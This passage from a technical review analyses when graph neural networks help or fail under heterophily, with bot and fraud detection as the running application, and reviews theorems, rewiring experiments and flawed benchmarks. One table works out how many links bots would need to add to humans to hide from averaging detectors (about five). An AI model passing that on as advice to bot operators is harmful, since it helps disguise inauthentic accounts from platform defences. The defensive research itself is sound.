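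The gaps that Wu and colleagues measured on Twitter lead to similar or higher thresholds. In TwiBot-20, the threshold is about 92 neighbours for the follower relation and 128 for the following relation. In TwiBot-22, the corresponding thresholds are about 470 and 1,670. If label errors hide a true gap of 16 points in TwiBot-22's follower relation, about 39 neighbours would be enough. In MGTAB, where adjusted homophily is 0.79, two would be enough.

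The rarity of bots also limits how informative heterophily can be. If the bots on the example platform stopped linking to each other, $a$ would be 0 and $b$ would be 0.11, so the threshold would again be 81. The bots cannot become more heterophilic than this, whereas perfect homophily would raise $a-b$ to 1. If bots hold a small share $f$ of all link ends, the largest gap between $a$ and $b$ that heterophily can produce is $f/(1-f)$, because a human's neighbours are almost all human whatever the bots do.

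Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025), in *Limits of message passing for node classification*, prove that, within block models, the graphs that best carry class information over several rounds consist of separate clusters. Each cluster has either a single class, as in ordinary homophily, or two classes that link only to each other, as in the toy graph. The theorem allows classes of any size, but if every link joined a bot to a human, both classes would have the same total number of links. Where bots are a tenth of the accounts, each bot would then need, on average, nine times as many links as each human. The toy graph is therefore a poor model of a platform with few bots, unless those bots are unusually well connected.

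### Keeping a node's own features separate

The degree threshold compares a node's own features with the average of its neighbours' features, as if a model had to choose between them. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2020 how a GNN can use both. Their network, H2GCN, follows three design principles:

- It keeps a node's own representation separate from the combined representation of its neighbours.
- It aggregates the neighbours of neighbours as a group of their own, alongside the direct neighbours.
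- It keeps the results of all rounds and gives them to the final classifier together.

For the last principle, they argue that early rounds preserve differences between linked nodes that later rounds smooth away, and they prove that class labels contain more of these sharp differences when homophily is lower. The other two principles each have a theorem that applies directly to dissimilar neighbours.

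The theorem on own features compares a layer that adds a node's features to the sum of its neighbours' features with a layer that sums the neighbours only. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features state each node's class exactly, that the training set contains equally many nodes of each class, and that every training node has $d$ neighbours. A share $h$ of those neighbours belong to the node's own class, and the other classes divide the remainder equally. Their measure of robustness is how far the number of neighbours from one other class must depart from the expected number before the layer misclassifies the node. With $k$ classes, the layer that mixes in the node's own features is less robust when

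$$h<\frac{1-k+2d}{2kd}$$

For two classes this is $h<\frac12-\frac{1}{4d}$, or 0.475 with ten neighbours.

For example, a node might have ten neighbours, two from its own class and eight from the other. The neighbours-only layer learns to recognise the node's class by this surplus of six, and it fails if more than six of the eight go missing. If the node also counts itself, its own class has three members and the surplus falls to five, so mixing loses the equivalent of one neighbour. In the toy graph, where each node has only one neighbour, this loss makes the two classes indistinguishable, because a blue node averages 0 and 1, an orange node averages 1 and 0, and both get 0.5.

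For a node with many neighbours, a loss of one is trivial, so the theorem explains little of the large gains that Zhu and colleagues obtained from separation in their experiments. The neighbours-only layer also discards the node's own features, whereas H2GCN keeps them as a separate input. The theorem therefore shows that mixing in those features can be worse than discarding them, but it does not cover the benefit of keeping them separate.

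That benefit can be worked out with the same arithmetic as the degree threshold. Take the separation between the classes in a node's own features as 1. The average of the neighbours alone gives a separation of $\sqrt{d}\,|a-b|$. One average over the node and its neighbours, as in a GCN, gives $|1+d(a-b)|/\sqrt{d+1}$. If a classifier receives the node's features and the neighbours' average as two inputs, their noise is independent, so the squares of the two separations add up to give $\sqrt{1+d(a-b)^2}$. With ten neighbours per node, the results are:

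| Graph | $a-b$ | Neighbours only | Own features mixed in | Own features kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, 90% of links within a class | 0.80 | 2.53 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| Equal classes, 10% of links within a class | −0.80 | 2.53 | 2.11 | 2.72 |
| Equal classes, 50% of links within a class | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Example platform, 20% of a bot's neighbours are bots | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
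| Example platform, no links between bots | −0.11 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 1.06 |

A value below 1 means the model does worse than it would by ignoring the graph. A model that keeps the two inputs separate never falls below 1 if it has enough training data to weight them correctly, but a model that mixes them falls below 1 in the last three rows. The bottom row is the most extreme because a bot's average, with the bot itself included, covers one bot among eleven accounts, which is almost exactly the same mix as in a human's average.

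The table also shows that separation has limited benefit. On the example platform it prevents a large loss, but it improves on the node's own features by only 6%, because the neighbourhood pattern contains so little useful information. These figures are optimistic in the same way as the degree threshold, so the real gain would be smaller.

The table and the theorem on own features lead to different conclusions about the example platform. By the theorem's robustness measure, mixing does harm only when $a-b$ is below $-1/(2d)$, that is, when bots have clearly fewer bot neighbours than humans have. Bots had more bot neighbours than humans did in all four relations that Wu and colleagues measured, even though only 6% to 29% of the bots' edges ended at other bots in three of the four. The theorem therefore gives no reason to avoid mixing there, but the table does, because it includes feature noise.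 A single average over eleven accounts gives a node's own features a weight of one eleventh, which discards much of the best evidence available.

### Neighbours of neighbours

Many summaries of H2GCN's appeal rest on its theorem about two-hop neighbours, meaning the neighbours of a node's neighbours. Even if a node's direct neighbours mostly belong to other classes, its two-hop neighbours may belong to the node's own class. Zhu and colleagues assume that the classes of a node's neighbours are independent once the node's own class is known, and that every class has the same share $h$ of same-class neighbours, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes.

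With two classes, a two-hop neighbour shares the node's class if both steps stay within a class or both cross over. The probability of this is $h^2+(1-h)^2$, where $h$ is the share of direct neighbours in the node's own class. If $h$ is 0.2, the probability is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, so most two-hop neighbours share the node's class. For any number of classes, a node's own class is at least as common among its two-hop neighbours as any other single class, because the difference is $(h-\rho)^2$, which cannot be negative. Here $\rho$ is the share of direct neighbours in each other class.

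But the advantage can be very small. With five classes and $h=0.1$, a node's own class makes up 21% of the two-hop neighbours and each other class makes up 20%.

When the classes are unequal, the result fails. On the example platform, 20% of a bot's neighbours are bots and 80% are humans, and 9% of a human's neighbours are bots. The share of bots among a bot's two-hop neighbours is therefore

$$0.20\times0.20+0.80\times0.089=0.11$$

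Under the theorem's assumptions, a bot with 20% same-class neighbours would have 68% same-class neighbours at two hops. On this platform it has only 11%, because most of a bot's neighbours are humans, and most of a human's neighbours are other humans.

Part of the theorem still holds for two classes of any size. The share of bots among two-hop neighbours is higher for bots than for humans by $(a-b)^2$, so bots are never under-represented around other bots at that distance. But when the one-hop gap is small, the two-hop gap is much smaller. On the example platform it falls from 0.11 to 0.012, and a node would need more than 6,500 two-hop neighbours before their average was more informative than its own features. With ten links per account, it has at most 90. Two-hop aggregation is promising where classes are balanced and most links cross between them, but it offers little where bots are few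 and the one-hop pattern is weak.

### Assumptions that account graphs break

The three results rest on assumptions that accounts on a platform rarely meet.

| Assumption | Results that need it | What account graphs look like |
|---|---|---|
| Every class has the same share of same-class neighbours | All three | In TwiBot-22's follower relation, 17% for bots and 88% for humans |
| All nodes of a class draw their neighbours from the same mix | All three | Fake followers, amplifiers and hubs have different neighbourhoods |
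| The classes of a node's neighbours are independent of one another | Degree threshold, two-hop theorem | Some operators build networks of bots that follow each other |
| The neighbours' features are independent of one another, apart from class | Degree threshold | People often follow accounts that share their politics |
| Features state the class exactly | Theorem on own features | Bots disguise their profiles |
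| Every node has the same number of links | Theorem on own features | A celebrity may have a thousand times as many as an ordinary user |

The review graphs of Dou and colleagues strongly violate the independence assumption because they link all reviews in a group to one another. A second hop therefore reaches largely the same reviews as the first and adds almost nothing new.

Fraud graphs generally have very uneven classes. *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection* lists ten, with between 1.3% and 21.8% abnormal nodes. Average node homophily is 0.013 for abnormal nodes and 0.997 for normal ones in a graph of loan guarantors, and 0.54 and 0.98 in a graph of financial transactions. Only two of the ten, a graph from the Chinese social platform Weibo (0.86 and 0.98) and a graph of crowd workers (0.48 and 0.68), come near the even pattern that the theorems require.

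The same 2026 paper makes the most direct attempt to drop these assumptions. Its random graph has a small abnormal class, and its nodes differ in how many links they tend to form and in whether they are more likely to link to their own class or the opposite one. The model averages over each node's neighbours and flips the sign of the average for heterophilic nodes, which undoes the swap seen in the toy graph. According to the theorem, a single linear boundary then separates all abnormal nodes from all normal ones, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of features grows.

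The proof does not fully support this when classes are unequal in size. Suppose that a tenth of the nodes are abnormal, that their features centre on −1 and those of normal nodes on +1, and that a preferred link is nine times as likely as any other. By the proof's own formula, half the neighbours of a homophilic abnormal node are abnormal, so its average is 0. Half the neighbours of a heterophilic normal node are abnormal too, so the negative of its average is also 0. Because the two groups have the same expected value, no boundary can separate them. The problem disappears when the classes are equal in size. The proof does show that abnormal and normal nodes fall in the right order within each type, so a classifier given each node's type could use a different boundary for each type.

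The theorem also assumes that we know which nodes are homophilic, which the detector can only estimate. It further requires a dense graph, where the typical number of neighbours is far above the square of the logarithm of the number of nodes. For the loan graph, with 3.7 million nodes, that square is about 230, but the average node has 2.3 neighbours. A graph of social friendships in the same collection has about 25 neighbours per node and would need many more than 240. Some of the smaller graphs, such as the one of Amazon reviewers, do meet the density condition.

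Rubin and colleagues relax the assumptions about features, allowing any number of classes and not requiring bell-shaped noise. They divide the noise into a part specific to each node, which averaging reduces, and a part that nodes share, which it does not. Aggregation improves on a node's own features only if the class signal it collects outweighs both parts. They show that aggregation cannot help a node with one neighbour from each of two classes, whatever the noise is like. If eight of ten neighbours belong to one class, a simple average helps when at least 36% of the noise is specific to individual nodes.

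In their simulations, this condition correctly predicted for 80% to 90% of nodes whether a GCN would do better than a network that ignores links. It is too lenient in one important case, since a node with five neighbours from each class can satisfy it even though every node with such a neighbourhood gets the same expected value, whatever its class. Their ratio measures how strongly a node's output responds to the centres of the classes, not exactly how far apart the two classes' outputs are.

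Shared noise matters for accounts because people who follow one another often share interests, language and politics. If the noise in any two neighbours' features has a correlation of $r$, averaging cannot reduce the noise below $\sqrt{r}$ times its original size, however many neighbours there are. The average can then beat a node's own features only if $|a-b|$ exceeds $\sqrt{r}$. On the example platform, if the correlation were just over 0.012, the average could not beat any account's own features, even for an account with a million followers.

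For more than two classes of equal size, Rubin and colleagues place the most difficult point at a same-class share of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes. With five classes that is 20%, which most papers would call strong heterophily. The difficulty again arises because nodes in every class have the same mix of neighbours.

Other recent theory keeps most of the older assumptions. *Beyond Fixed Depth* (2025) analyses how many rounds of aggregation help at different levels of homophily, but at least its main results still assume two classes, bell-shaped features and uniform averaging. *Learning over Positive and Negative Edges with Contrastive Message Passing* (Pao-Huang, Bereket and colleagues, 2026) considers the information in missing links, since two unlinked accounts are slightly more likely to differ in class. In its model, where communities are of equal size, missing links add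 most when homophily is high, links are dense and labels are few. They add little when homophily is low, so they are unlikely to compensate for a weak neighbourhood pattern among bots.

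## Experiments that add or remove dissimilar connections

Researchers can test the theory by changing a graph's links while keeping every node's features and label fixed, so any change in a model's accuracy comes from the links. The theory predicts that a GCN does badly when nodes of different classes have similar neighbours and well when they don't, regardless of homophily.

### Synthetic graphs at eleven levels of homophily

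In 2020, Zhu and colleagues tested H2GCN on graphs whose edge homophily they set in steps from 0 to 1. They built each graph by adding nodes one at a time. New nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, and a preset table controlled how often links crossed between classes. They gave each node the features of a real node from the corresponding class. The smaller graphs use features from the Cora citation network and have 1,490 nodes, five classes and about four links per node. The larger ones use features from a network of products and have 10,000 nodes, ten classes and about twelve links per node.

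The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Edge homophily | GCN, small | MLP, small | H2GCN, small | GCN, large | MLP, large | H2GCN, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 34 | 73 | 78 | 56 | 69 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 75 | 77 | 52 | 68 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 74 | 74 | 55 | 69 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 51 | 74 | 74 | 65 | 69 | 83 |
| 0.4 | 57 | 73 | 76 | 76 | 68 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 75 | 80 | 86 | 69 | 91 |

The MLP ignores links, so its scores vary only by chance. On the small graphs, the GCN scored below the MLP at a homophily of 0.5, but at 0.7 the GCN scored 85%, the MLP 72% and H2GCN 88%. On the large graphs, where each average covers three times as many neighbours, the GCN was already ahead of the MLP at 0.4.

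The links were still useful at low homophily, where the GCN scored poorly. On the large graphs, Zhu and colleagues also ran a version of H2GCN that used only a node's neighbours and two-hop neighbours, without the node's own features. Its accuracy was 64% at a homophily of 0, 47% at 0.1, 42% at 0.2 and 75% at 0.5, while guessing among ten equal classes gives 10%. If the cross-class links had been spread evenly over the other nine classes, all classes would have had the same mix of neighbours at a homophily of 0.1, and this version could hardly have beaten guessing. The preset preferences must therefore have favoured some pairs of classes over others.

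The GCN could not use this information because it averages a node's own features with those of its neighbours. Versions of H2GCN that mixed the two in this way lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy. Nodes with few links also lost more accuracy under heterophily. At a homophily of 0.2, the accuracy of the one-round version of H2GCN differed by 13 points between nodes with few and many links, compared with less than 3 points at 0.8. Both findings agree with the theory. However, Zhu and colleagues used a single group of settings for each model at all levels of homophily, so no model was tuned for the low end, which may have disadvantaged the GCN.

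### Adding links that follow a pattern

In 2021, Ma and colleagues added links between the seven classes of the real Cora network, which has an edge homophily of 0.81. To add a link, their procedure picks a random node, chooses another class according to a fixed pattern, and links the node to a random member of that class. The pattern amounts to arranging the classes in a ring and sending half of each class's new links to each of its two neighbours.

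As the number of added links rose to 24,072, homophily fell to 0.25. The GCN's accuracy first fell, then rose to 86%, higher than on the original graph. With 80,240 added links, homophily was down to 0.12 and accuracy was approaching 100%.

The curve has this shape because the original and added links follow different patterns. A paper's original neighbours come mostly from its own field, while its added neighbours come from two adjacent fields. A few added links only blur the first pattern, but at a homophily of 0.25 about 70% of the links are added and the second pattern dominates. Part of the recovery probably comes from the larger number of links.

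Ma and colleagues introduced a noise parameter, $\gamma$, to separate homophily from the pattern of links between classes. For each new link, the procedure ignores the ring with probability $\gamma$ and picks one of the six other classes at random. With $\gamma = 0$, all new links follow the ring. With $\gamma = 0.4$, a node sends about 37% of its new links to each adjacent class and 7% to each of the other four. With $\gamma = 1$, every other class receives 17%. Changing $\gamma$ affects which classes the links join but not how many links cross between classes, so graphs with the same number of added links have the same homophily.

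At a homophily of 0.25, accuracy was clearly lower for higher $\gamma$, so homophily cannot explain the difference. The V shape appeared at $\gamma = 0.4$ on Cora and at 0.2 on Citeseer, another citation network, but when $\gamma$ was too high, accuracy only fell. The falling curve might still turn upwards if more links were added, because random cross-class links never join a node to its own class. With seven equal classes, the hardest point is when one seventh (14%) of a node's neighbours share its class. Below that, the shortage of same-class neighbours would itself become a pattern.

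*Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)* (2025) adds up to 15,000 cross-class links to Cora, keeping the proportions in which each class already links to the others. This avoids the possible objection that no real network links its classes in a ring. The paper concludes that GCNs may still do well under heterophily if the graph's spectrum, meaning the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix that describes its links, is favourable.

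These results are compatible with the failures that Zhu and colleagues reported. The cross-class links in Zhu's graphs carried some information about class, but less than the sharp ring pattern does. Those small graphs also had only four links per node, whereas Ma and colleagues had more than tripled the number of links in Cora by the time accuracy reached 86%. Even at similar levels of homophily, a GCN can be far less accurate than an MLP on graphs like Zhu's and classify almost perfectly on graphs like Ma's.

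### The same curve for bots and humans

The noise parameter has no equivalent in a graph with only two classes, because a bot's links outside its own class can only lead to humans. These links can still be uninformative if bots and humans end up with the same share of bot neighbours.

The example platform, with 100 bots, 900 humans and ten links per account, shows how this could happen. Suppose each bot keeps its links and adds some to randomly chosen humans. The last column gives the degree threshold, the number of neighbours above which averaging helps.

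| Links added per bot | Share of bots among bots' neighbours | Share of bots among humans' neighbours | Edge homophily | Neighbours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.76 | more than 80,000 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 28 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 7 |

Adding about five links per bot hides the bots almost perfectly, although it lowers edge homophily only from 0.84 to 0.76. Adding more makes the bots easier to find again if the detector is retrained on the new links, so an operator who wants to hide them would do best to stop at about five.

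In *HOFA*, Ye, He and colleagues (2023) added links between bots and humans in Cresci-15, a dataset of 3,351 bots and 1,950 humans, and kept all existing links. This lowered the graph's homophily score in steps from 0.98, where 0 means random linking and 1 means perfect homophily. Accuracy fell for the GCN and for GAT, a graph attention network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It stayed fairly stable for RGT, a bot detector that applies attention separately to "following" and "follower" links.

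On a version with a score of 0.38, the GCN classified 75% of accounts correctly, compared with 88% for an MLP, 94% for GAT, 95% for H2GCN, and 97% for BotRGCN and RGT. The added links therefore harmed plain averaging much more than models that weight neighbours or treat a node's own features separately. The real TwiBot-20 graph and MGTAB score even lower on the same measure, at 0.11 and 0.21. MGTAB's low score supports the suspicion that its edge homophily of 0.92 comes mostly from links between humans.

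### Removing links between bots and humans

In 2023, Wu and colleagues did the reverse, removing the links between bots and humans from TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 a tenth at a time and measuring the accuracy of a GCN, GAT, BotRGCN and RGT. All four improved steadily on both datasets and had nearly equal accuracy once no such links remained. Wu and colleagues conclude that these links harm bot detection, and suspect that the models differ mainly in how well they handle them.

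They plot the gains without stating their size, but the models' scores on the unaltered graphs imply a minimum. On TwiBot-20, those scores ranged from 77.5% for the GCN to 86.6% for RGT. Since RGT also improved and the two ended with nearly equal scores, the GCN must have gained about nine points or more. On TwiBot-22, where RGT was the weakest at 76.5% and BotRGCN the strongest at 79.7%, RGT must have gained about three points or more.

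This procedure can't be used to find bots, because deciding which links to remove requires knowing which accounts are bots. It also probably exaggerates the harm that the links do. After the removal, any two labelled accounts that are still linked belong to the same class, so the graph contains information about the labels the model is supposed to predict. The number of remaining links also helps distinguish bots from humans. In TwiBot-22's following relation, the average bot would keep about 6% of its links to other accounts and the average human about 96%. Almost any method of averaging would work on such a graph, which may be why the four models performed about equally well.

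*Revisiting Graph-Based Fraud Detection in Sight of Heterophily and Spectrum* (2023) includes the control that this experiment lacks. It removed cross-class links from the Amazon and Yelp review graphs, first from the whole graph and then only from the part used for training. It tested three kinds of filter. A low-pass filter smooths a node towards its neighbours, as a GCN does. A high-pass filter emphasises how the node differs from its neighbours, and a band-pass filter lies in between.

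When cross-class links were removed from the whole graph, the low-pass and band-pass filters improved and the high-pass filter got steadily worse. When they were removed only from the training graph, the low-pass filter remained poor and the other two declined. Only the second experiment resembles what a platform could do, because a platform knows the labels of only its training accounts. The improvement in the first experiment therefore depended on changing the links of the accounts under test. The decline in the second may also have happened simply because the filters were trained on a graph without cross-class links and then tested on one that had them.

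Removing all the links has the opposite effect to removing only the cross-class ones. In 2022, Feng and colleagues removed the graph component from six graph-based bot detectors, and all six did worse on both datasets tested. The loss was generally larger for BotRGCN and RGT. The links therefore helped these detectors overall, even though many of the links connected bots to humans.

### Rewiring experiments from 2026

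Most of these experiments change a node's number of neighbours as well as its homophily, because they add or remove links. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, changed links while keeping each node's number of links constant. In one version the changes moved each node's homophily towards the graph's average, and in the other they were random. They tested the GCN and GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average. Both models had been trained on the original graphs and were not retrained.

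In every case, making nodes more homophilic improved performance, even in graphs where homophilic nodes are rare. This is evidence that low homophily does some harm to these simple models beyond the effect of having few neighbours or an unusual neighbourhood. The result is consistent with the V-shaped curve because Ma and colleagues added a sharp pattern that a GCN could learn, while Ness and colleagues gave their models no chance to learn the altered links.

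More homophily does not help every model. *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* (2026) presents GLARE, a method that rewires a graph independently of the classifier. On Roman-empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article in which a word's class is its grammatical role, GLARE raised adjusted homophily by 0.74, but the accuracy of strong classifiers fell. This suggests that the deleted links carried information these classifiers could use, since a word's neighbours can reveal its grammatical role because their roles differ from its own. The graph's adjusted homophily was near zero before the rewiring, so links can be useful at that score when there are many classes. With only two classes, a score near zero makes direct neighbours uninformative, so a bot detector has less to lose than a word classifier from deleting cross-class links.

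### Accounts that choose their own links

The links in these experiments are random, whereas operators choose whom their bots follow. Ma and colleagues added links equally to every class, but an operator can add links only from its own accounts. It can also choose to follow popular accounts, or accounts that share a language and an interest. These choices make neighbours resemble one another in ways that random links do not. Links chosen to mislead a known detector would be even more harmful.

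Holding the features fixed makes the experiments easy to interpret but less realistic. A bot that follows fifty more people has a higher following count, which detectors such as BotRGCN use as a feature, and it may gain followers in return. The added links could therefore make its profile more conspicuous, which would offset some of the benefit of hiding its neighbourhood. Experiments that alter the links but not the profiles leave out this effect.

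Ma and colleagues trained a GCN on each altered graph, so the right arm of the V offers no protection against links that an operator changes after training, at least until the platform retrains its detector. Ness and colleagues came closer to this situation by testing models that were already trained, but their graphs contain citations, words and products, which cannot respond to a detector.

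## Comparisons of models on real heterophilic graphs

Experiments on altered graphs show how heterophily can affect a GNN under controlled conditions, but researchers disagree about whether it does enough harm on real graphs to justify special models. Their arguments rest mostly on results from a small set of public datasets, several of which turned out to be faulty.

### Early claims and a tuned GCN

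The first specialised models appeared around 2020. Besides H2GCN, they included CPGNN, which learns how compatible each pair of classes is, and GPR-GNN, which learns how much weight to give each round of aggregation. Papers presenting such models generally argued that ordinary GNNs depend on homophily, and most tested their models on the same six graphs, which *Geom-GCN* had brought into use. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of linked Wikipedia articles. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin consist of web pages from university computer science departments. Actor connects actors named on the same Wikipedia page.

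In 2021, Ma and colleagues tuned the training settings of a plain GCN and compared it with the specialised models. Chameleon and Squirrel both have an edge homophily of about 0.2. On Chameleon, the GCN reached 68% accuracy, compared with 57% and 59% for two versions of H2GCN, 66% for GPR-GNN and 48% for an MLP. On Squirrel, it reached 54%, compared with 36% and 38% for H2GCN, 51% for GPR-GNN and 32% for the MLP.

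On Actor, Cornell, Wisconsin and Texas, however, the GCN did worse than the MLP. To explain the difference, Ma and colleagues measured how similar the mix of classes is around pairs of nodes. On Chameleon, two nodes of the same class usually have more similar neighbourhoods than two nodes of different classes. On Actor, same-class and different-class pairs are almost equally similar, so averaging over neighbours reveals little about a node's class. This agrees with their theory, but the Chameleon and Squirrel results had a problem that was noticed only later.

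### Duplicate pages in the standard datasets

The nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel are articles grouped into five classes by traffic. In *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found large groups of nodes with identical monthly traffic and neighbours, including a group of 92 in Chameleon. Duplicates make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277. A data collection error probably caused them, because nearly every group matches one other node that has the same traffic and outgoing links but also has incoming links, as a real article would.

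Duplicate nodes, which share the same list of neighbours, ended up in both the training data and the test data. A model could therefore classify a test node by recognising its list of neighbours from training, without learning anything general about heterophily. GraphSAGE classified 75% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly but only 46% of its other nodes.

Removing the duplicates changed the models' scores and their ranking. The table gives accuracy in per cent. FSGNN selects among features averaged over several distances, GloGNN uses nodes from the whole graph, and FAGCN can add or subtract a neighbour's features.

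| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, cleaned | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.2 | 40.9 |
| H2GCN | 29.5 | 35.1 | 46.3 | 26.8 |
| FSGNN | 68.9 | 35.9 | 77.9 | 40.6 |
| GloGNN | 61.2 | 35.1 | 70.0 | 25.9 |
| FAGCN | 47.6 | 41.1 | 64.2 | 41.9 |

Among 17 models, FSGNN fell from first place to tenth on Squirrel and to fourth on Chameleon. GloGNN fell from third place to last on Chameleon. The GCN rose from sixth to second on Squirrel and from tenth to third on Chameleon.

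The duplicates also weaken the evidence of Ma and colleagues, whose GCN beat an MLP by 20 points on the original Chameleon. On the cleaned version, Platonov and colleagues' GCN led a network that ignores links by only about four points, and both scores varied by at least as much between runs. The GCN still beat H2GCN, but neither cleaned graph is good evidence that averaging works well under heterophily. The experiments that added links to Cora do not have this problem.

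The three university graphs are unreliable for a different reason. They have between 183 and 251 nodes, and one class in Texas has a single member. If the test set is a fifth of a 183-node graph, one misclassified page changes accuracy by almost three percentage points.

### Standard and specialised models on new graphs

Platonov and colleagues built five replacement graphs with between 10,000 and 49,000 nodes:

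- Roman-empire, the graph of words and grammatical roles from the GLARE experiment, links words that are adjacent or grammatically connected.
- Amazon-ratings links products that customers often buy together, and the class is the average rating.
- Minesweeper is a grid of cells, a fifth of which contain mines.
- Tolokers links workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka who did the same task. The aim is to identify the 22% who received a ban from a project.
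- Questions links users of the question-and-answer site Yandex Q if one answered the other. The aim is to predict which users remained active, as 97% did, and which ended up deleted or blocked.

The table shows accuracy for the first two graphs and ROC AUC for the others. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 50% is no better than guessing. The "no links" model is an MLP with residual connections. GAT-sep is a GAT that keeps each node's own representation separate from its neighbours' combined representation.

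| Graph | Adjusted homophily | No links | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | GAT-sep | H2GCN | FSGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | −0.05 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 60.1 | 79.9 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.14 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 52.7 | 36.5 | 52.7 |
| Minesweeper | 0.01 | 50.9 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| Tolokers | 0.09 | 73.0 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 73.4 | 82.8 |
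| Questions | 0.02 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 63.6 | 78.9 |

Standard GNNs took 13 of the 15 top-three places on the five graphs. Of the eight specialised models, only FSGNN consistently did well, and H2GCN did worse than the model that doesn't use links on three graphs. Platonov and colleagues concluded that recent progress on heterophily was "largely illusionary".

That conclusion is fair to the specialised models as a whole, but less fair to the ideas behind them. GraphSAGE and GAT-sep perform well partly because they separate a node's own representation from its neighbours', which is one of H2GCN's three principles. Platonov and colleagues also strengthened their standard GNNs with residual connections, normalisation (which keeps the numbers in each layer on a similar scale) and a small MLP after each round of aggregation. These models are therefore considerably more capable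 than the plain GCN that the early papers criticised.

Minesweeper also shows why adjusted homophily cannot predict by itself whether links will help. The mines are placed at random, so a cell's neighbours are hardly more likely than chance to share its class. But each cell's features include the number of mines around it, hidden for half of the cells, so a neighbour's count depends partly on whether the cell itself is a mine. The theory of averaging assumes that a neighbour's features depend only on the neighbour's own class, which is false here.

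### Three kinds of heterophilic graph

Luan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*, ran experiments to try to identify which graphs are difficult. They tuned four simple models on 27 datasets. They compared a GCN with a two-layer MLP, and SGC, which averages features once and applies a linear classifier, with the same classifier without averaging. The models in each pair differ only in the averaging.

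| Group | Number of datasets | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 10 | Averaging lowers the score in both pairs | Cornell, Texas, Roman-empire |
| Benign | 6 | Averaging raises the score in both pairs | Chameleon, Amazon-ratings |
| Ambiguous | 5 | The two pairs disagree | Cleaned Squirrel, Pokec |
| Homophilic | 6 | Edge and node homophily are clearly above 0.5 | Cora, Tolokers, Questions |

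Luan and colleagues' handbook, published the same year, uses the same division and lists fraud and bot detection among the applications affected by heterophily.

Luan and colleagues recommend testing new models on malignant and ambiguous graphs, because good results on benign ones do not show that a model can cope with harmful links. By that standard, few specialised models did well. For each dataset, they took the best score among the four simple models as the baseline. They report that only three of eleven specialised models had a better average rank than this baseline (5.9): ACM-GCN (2.9), FSGNN (4.4) and GloGNN (5.6). However, their figures show that FAGCN (5.7) also beat it. Since the baseline can be a different model on each graph, it is harder to beat than any single simple model. Several specialised models ran out of memory on the larger graphs, so their ranks cover fewer datasets.

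ACM-GCN, the best of them, computes three versions of each node's representation. One averages over the node's neighbours, one emphasises differences from them, and one ignores them. The model learns how to mix the three for each node.

The division counts Tolokers and Questions as homophilic because most of their edges join nodes of the same class, although their adjusted homophily is close to zero. The same rule could exclude a fraud graph from the difficult cases.

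The second weakness is that the label "malignant" depends on the model as much as on the graph. On Roman-empire, Luan and colleagues' GCN scored 49% and their MLP, which ignores the links, scored 66%, so the links seemed harmful. Platonov and colleagues' GCN scored 74% on the same graph, eight points more than their model without links. A GCN in a third study scored 91%.

### What tuning changed

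That 91% comes from *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, in which Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) tuned a GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on 18 datasets. They tried one to ten rounds of aggregation, with and without residual connections and normalisation, and several rates of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). They compared these models mainly with graph transformers, which can let every node attend to every other node, but also with five models designed for heterophily. On 17 of the 18 datasets, including five of the six smaller heterophilic graphs, one of the three classic GNNs came first. The exception was Roman-empire, where a transformer scored 92.7% and the GCN 91.3%.

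The comparison slightly favours the classic models. Luo and colleagues retuned the transformers but took the scores of the specialised models from earlier papers. Some of those models might also have improved with retuning.

To find out which settings mattered, they removed one at a time from the tuned GCN:

| GCN version | Roman-empire | Amazon-ratings | Minesweeper | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
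| Earlier published score | 73.7 | 48.7 | 89.8 | 76.1 |
| Tuned | 91.3 | 53.8 | 97.9 | 79.0 |
| Tuned, without residual connections | 74.8 | 51.1 | 86.5 | 75.9 |
| Tuned, without dropout | 85.1 | 51.4 | 94.3 | 76.6 |

Residual connections made the largest difference on every graph except Amazon-ratings and Questions, where dropout mattered about as much. On Roman-empire they account for almost the whole improvement. The reason is visible in the formula for one round, which leaves out normalisation and dropout here:

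$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(h_i^{(l)}\,W_r^{(l)} + \sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

The first term multiplies the node's own representation by a learned matrix $W_r^{(l)}$, and a different matrix multiplies the sum over its neighbours. The tuned GCN therefore transforms a node's own features separately from its neighbours', as GraphSAGE does. This is presumably why GraphSAGE's best configuration on Roman-empire reached 91.1% without residual connections.

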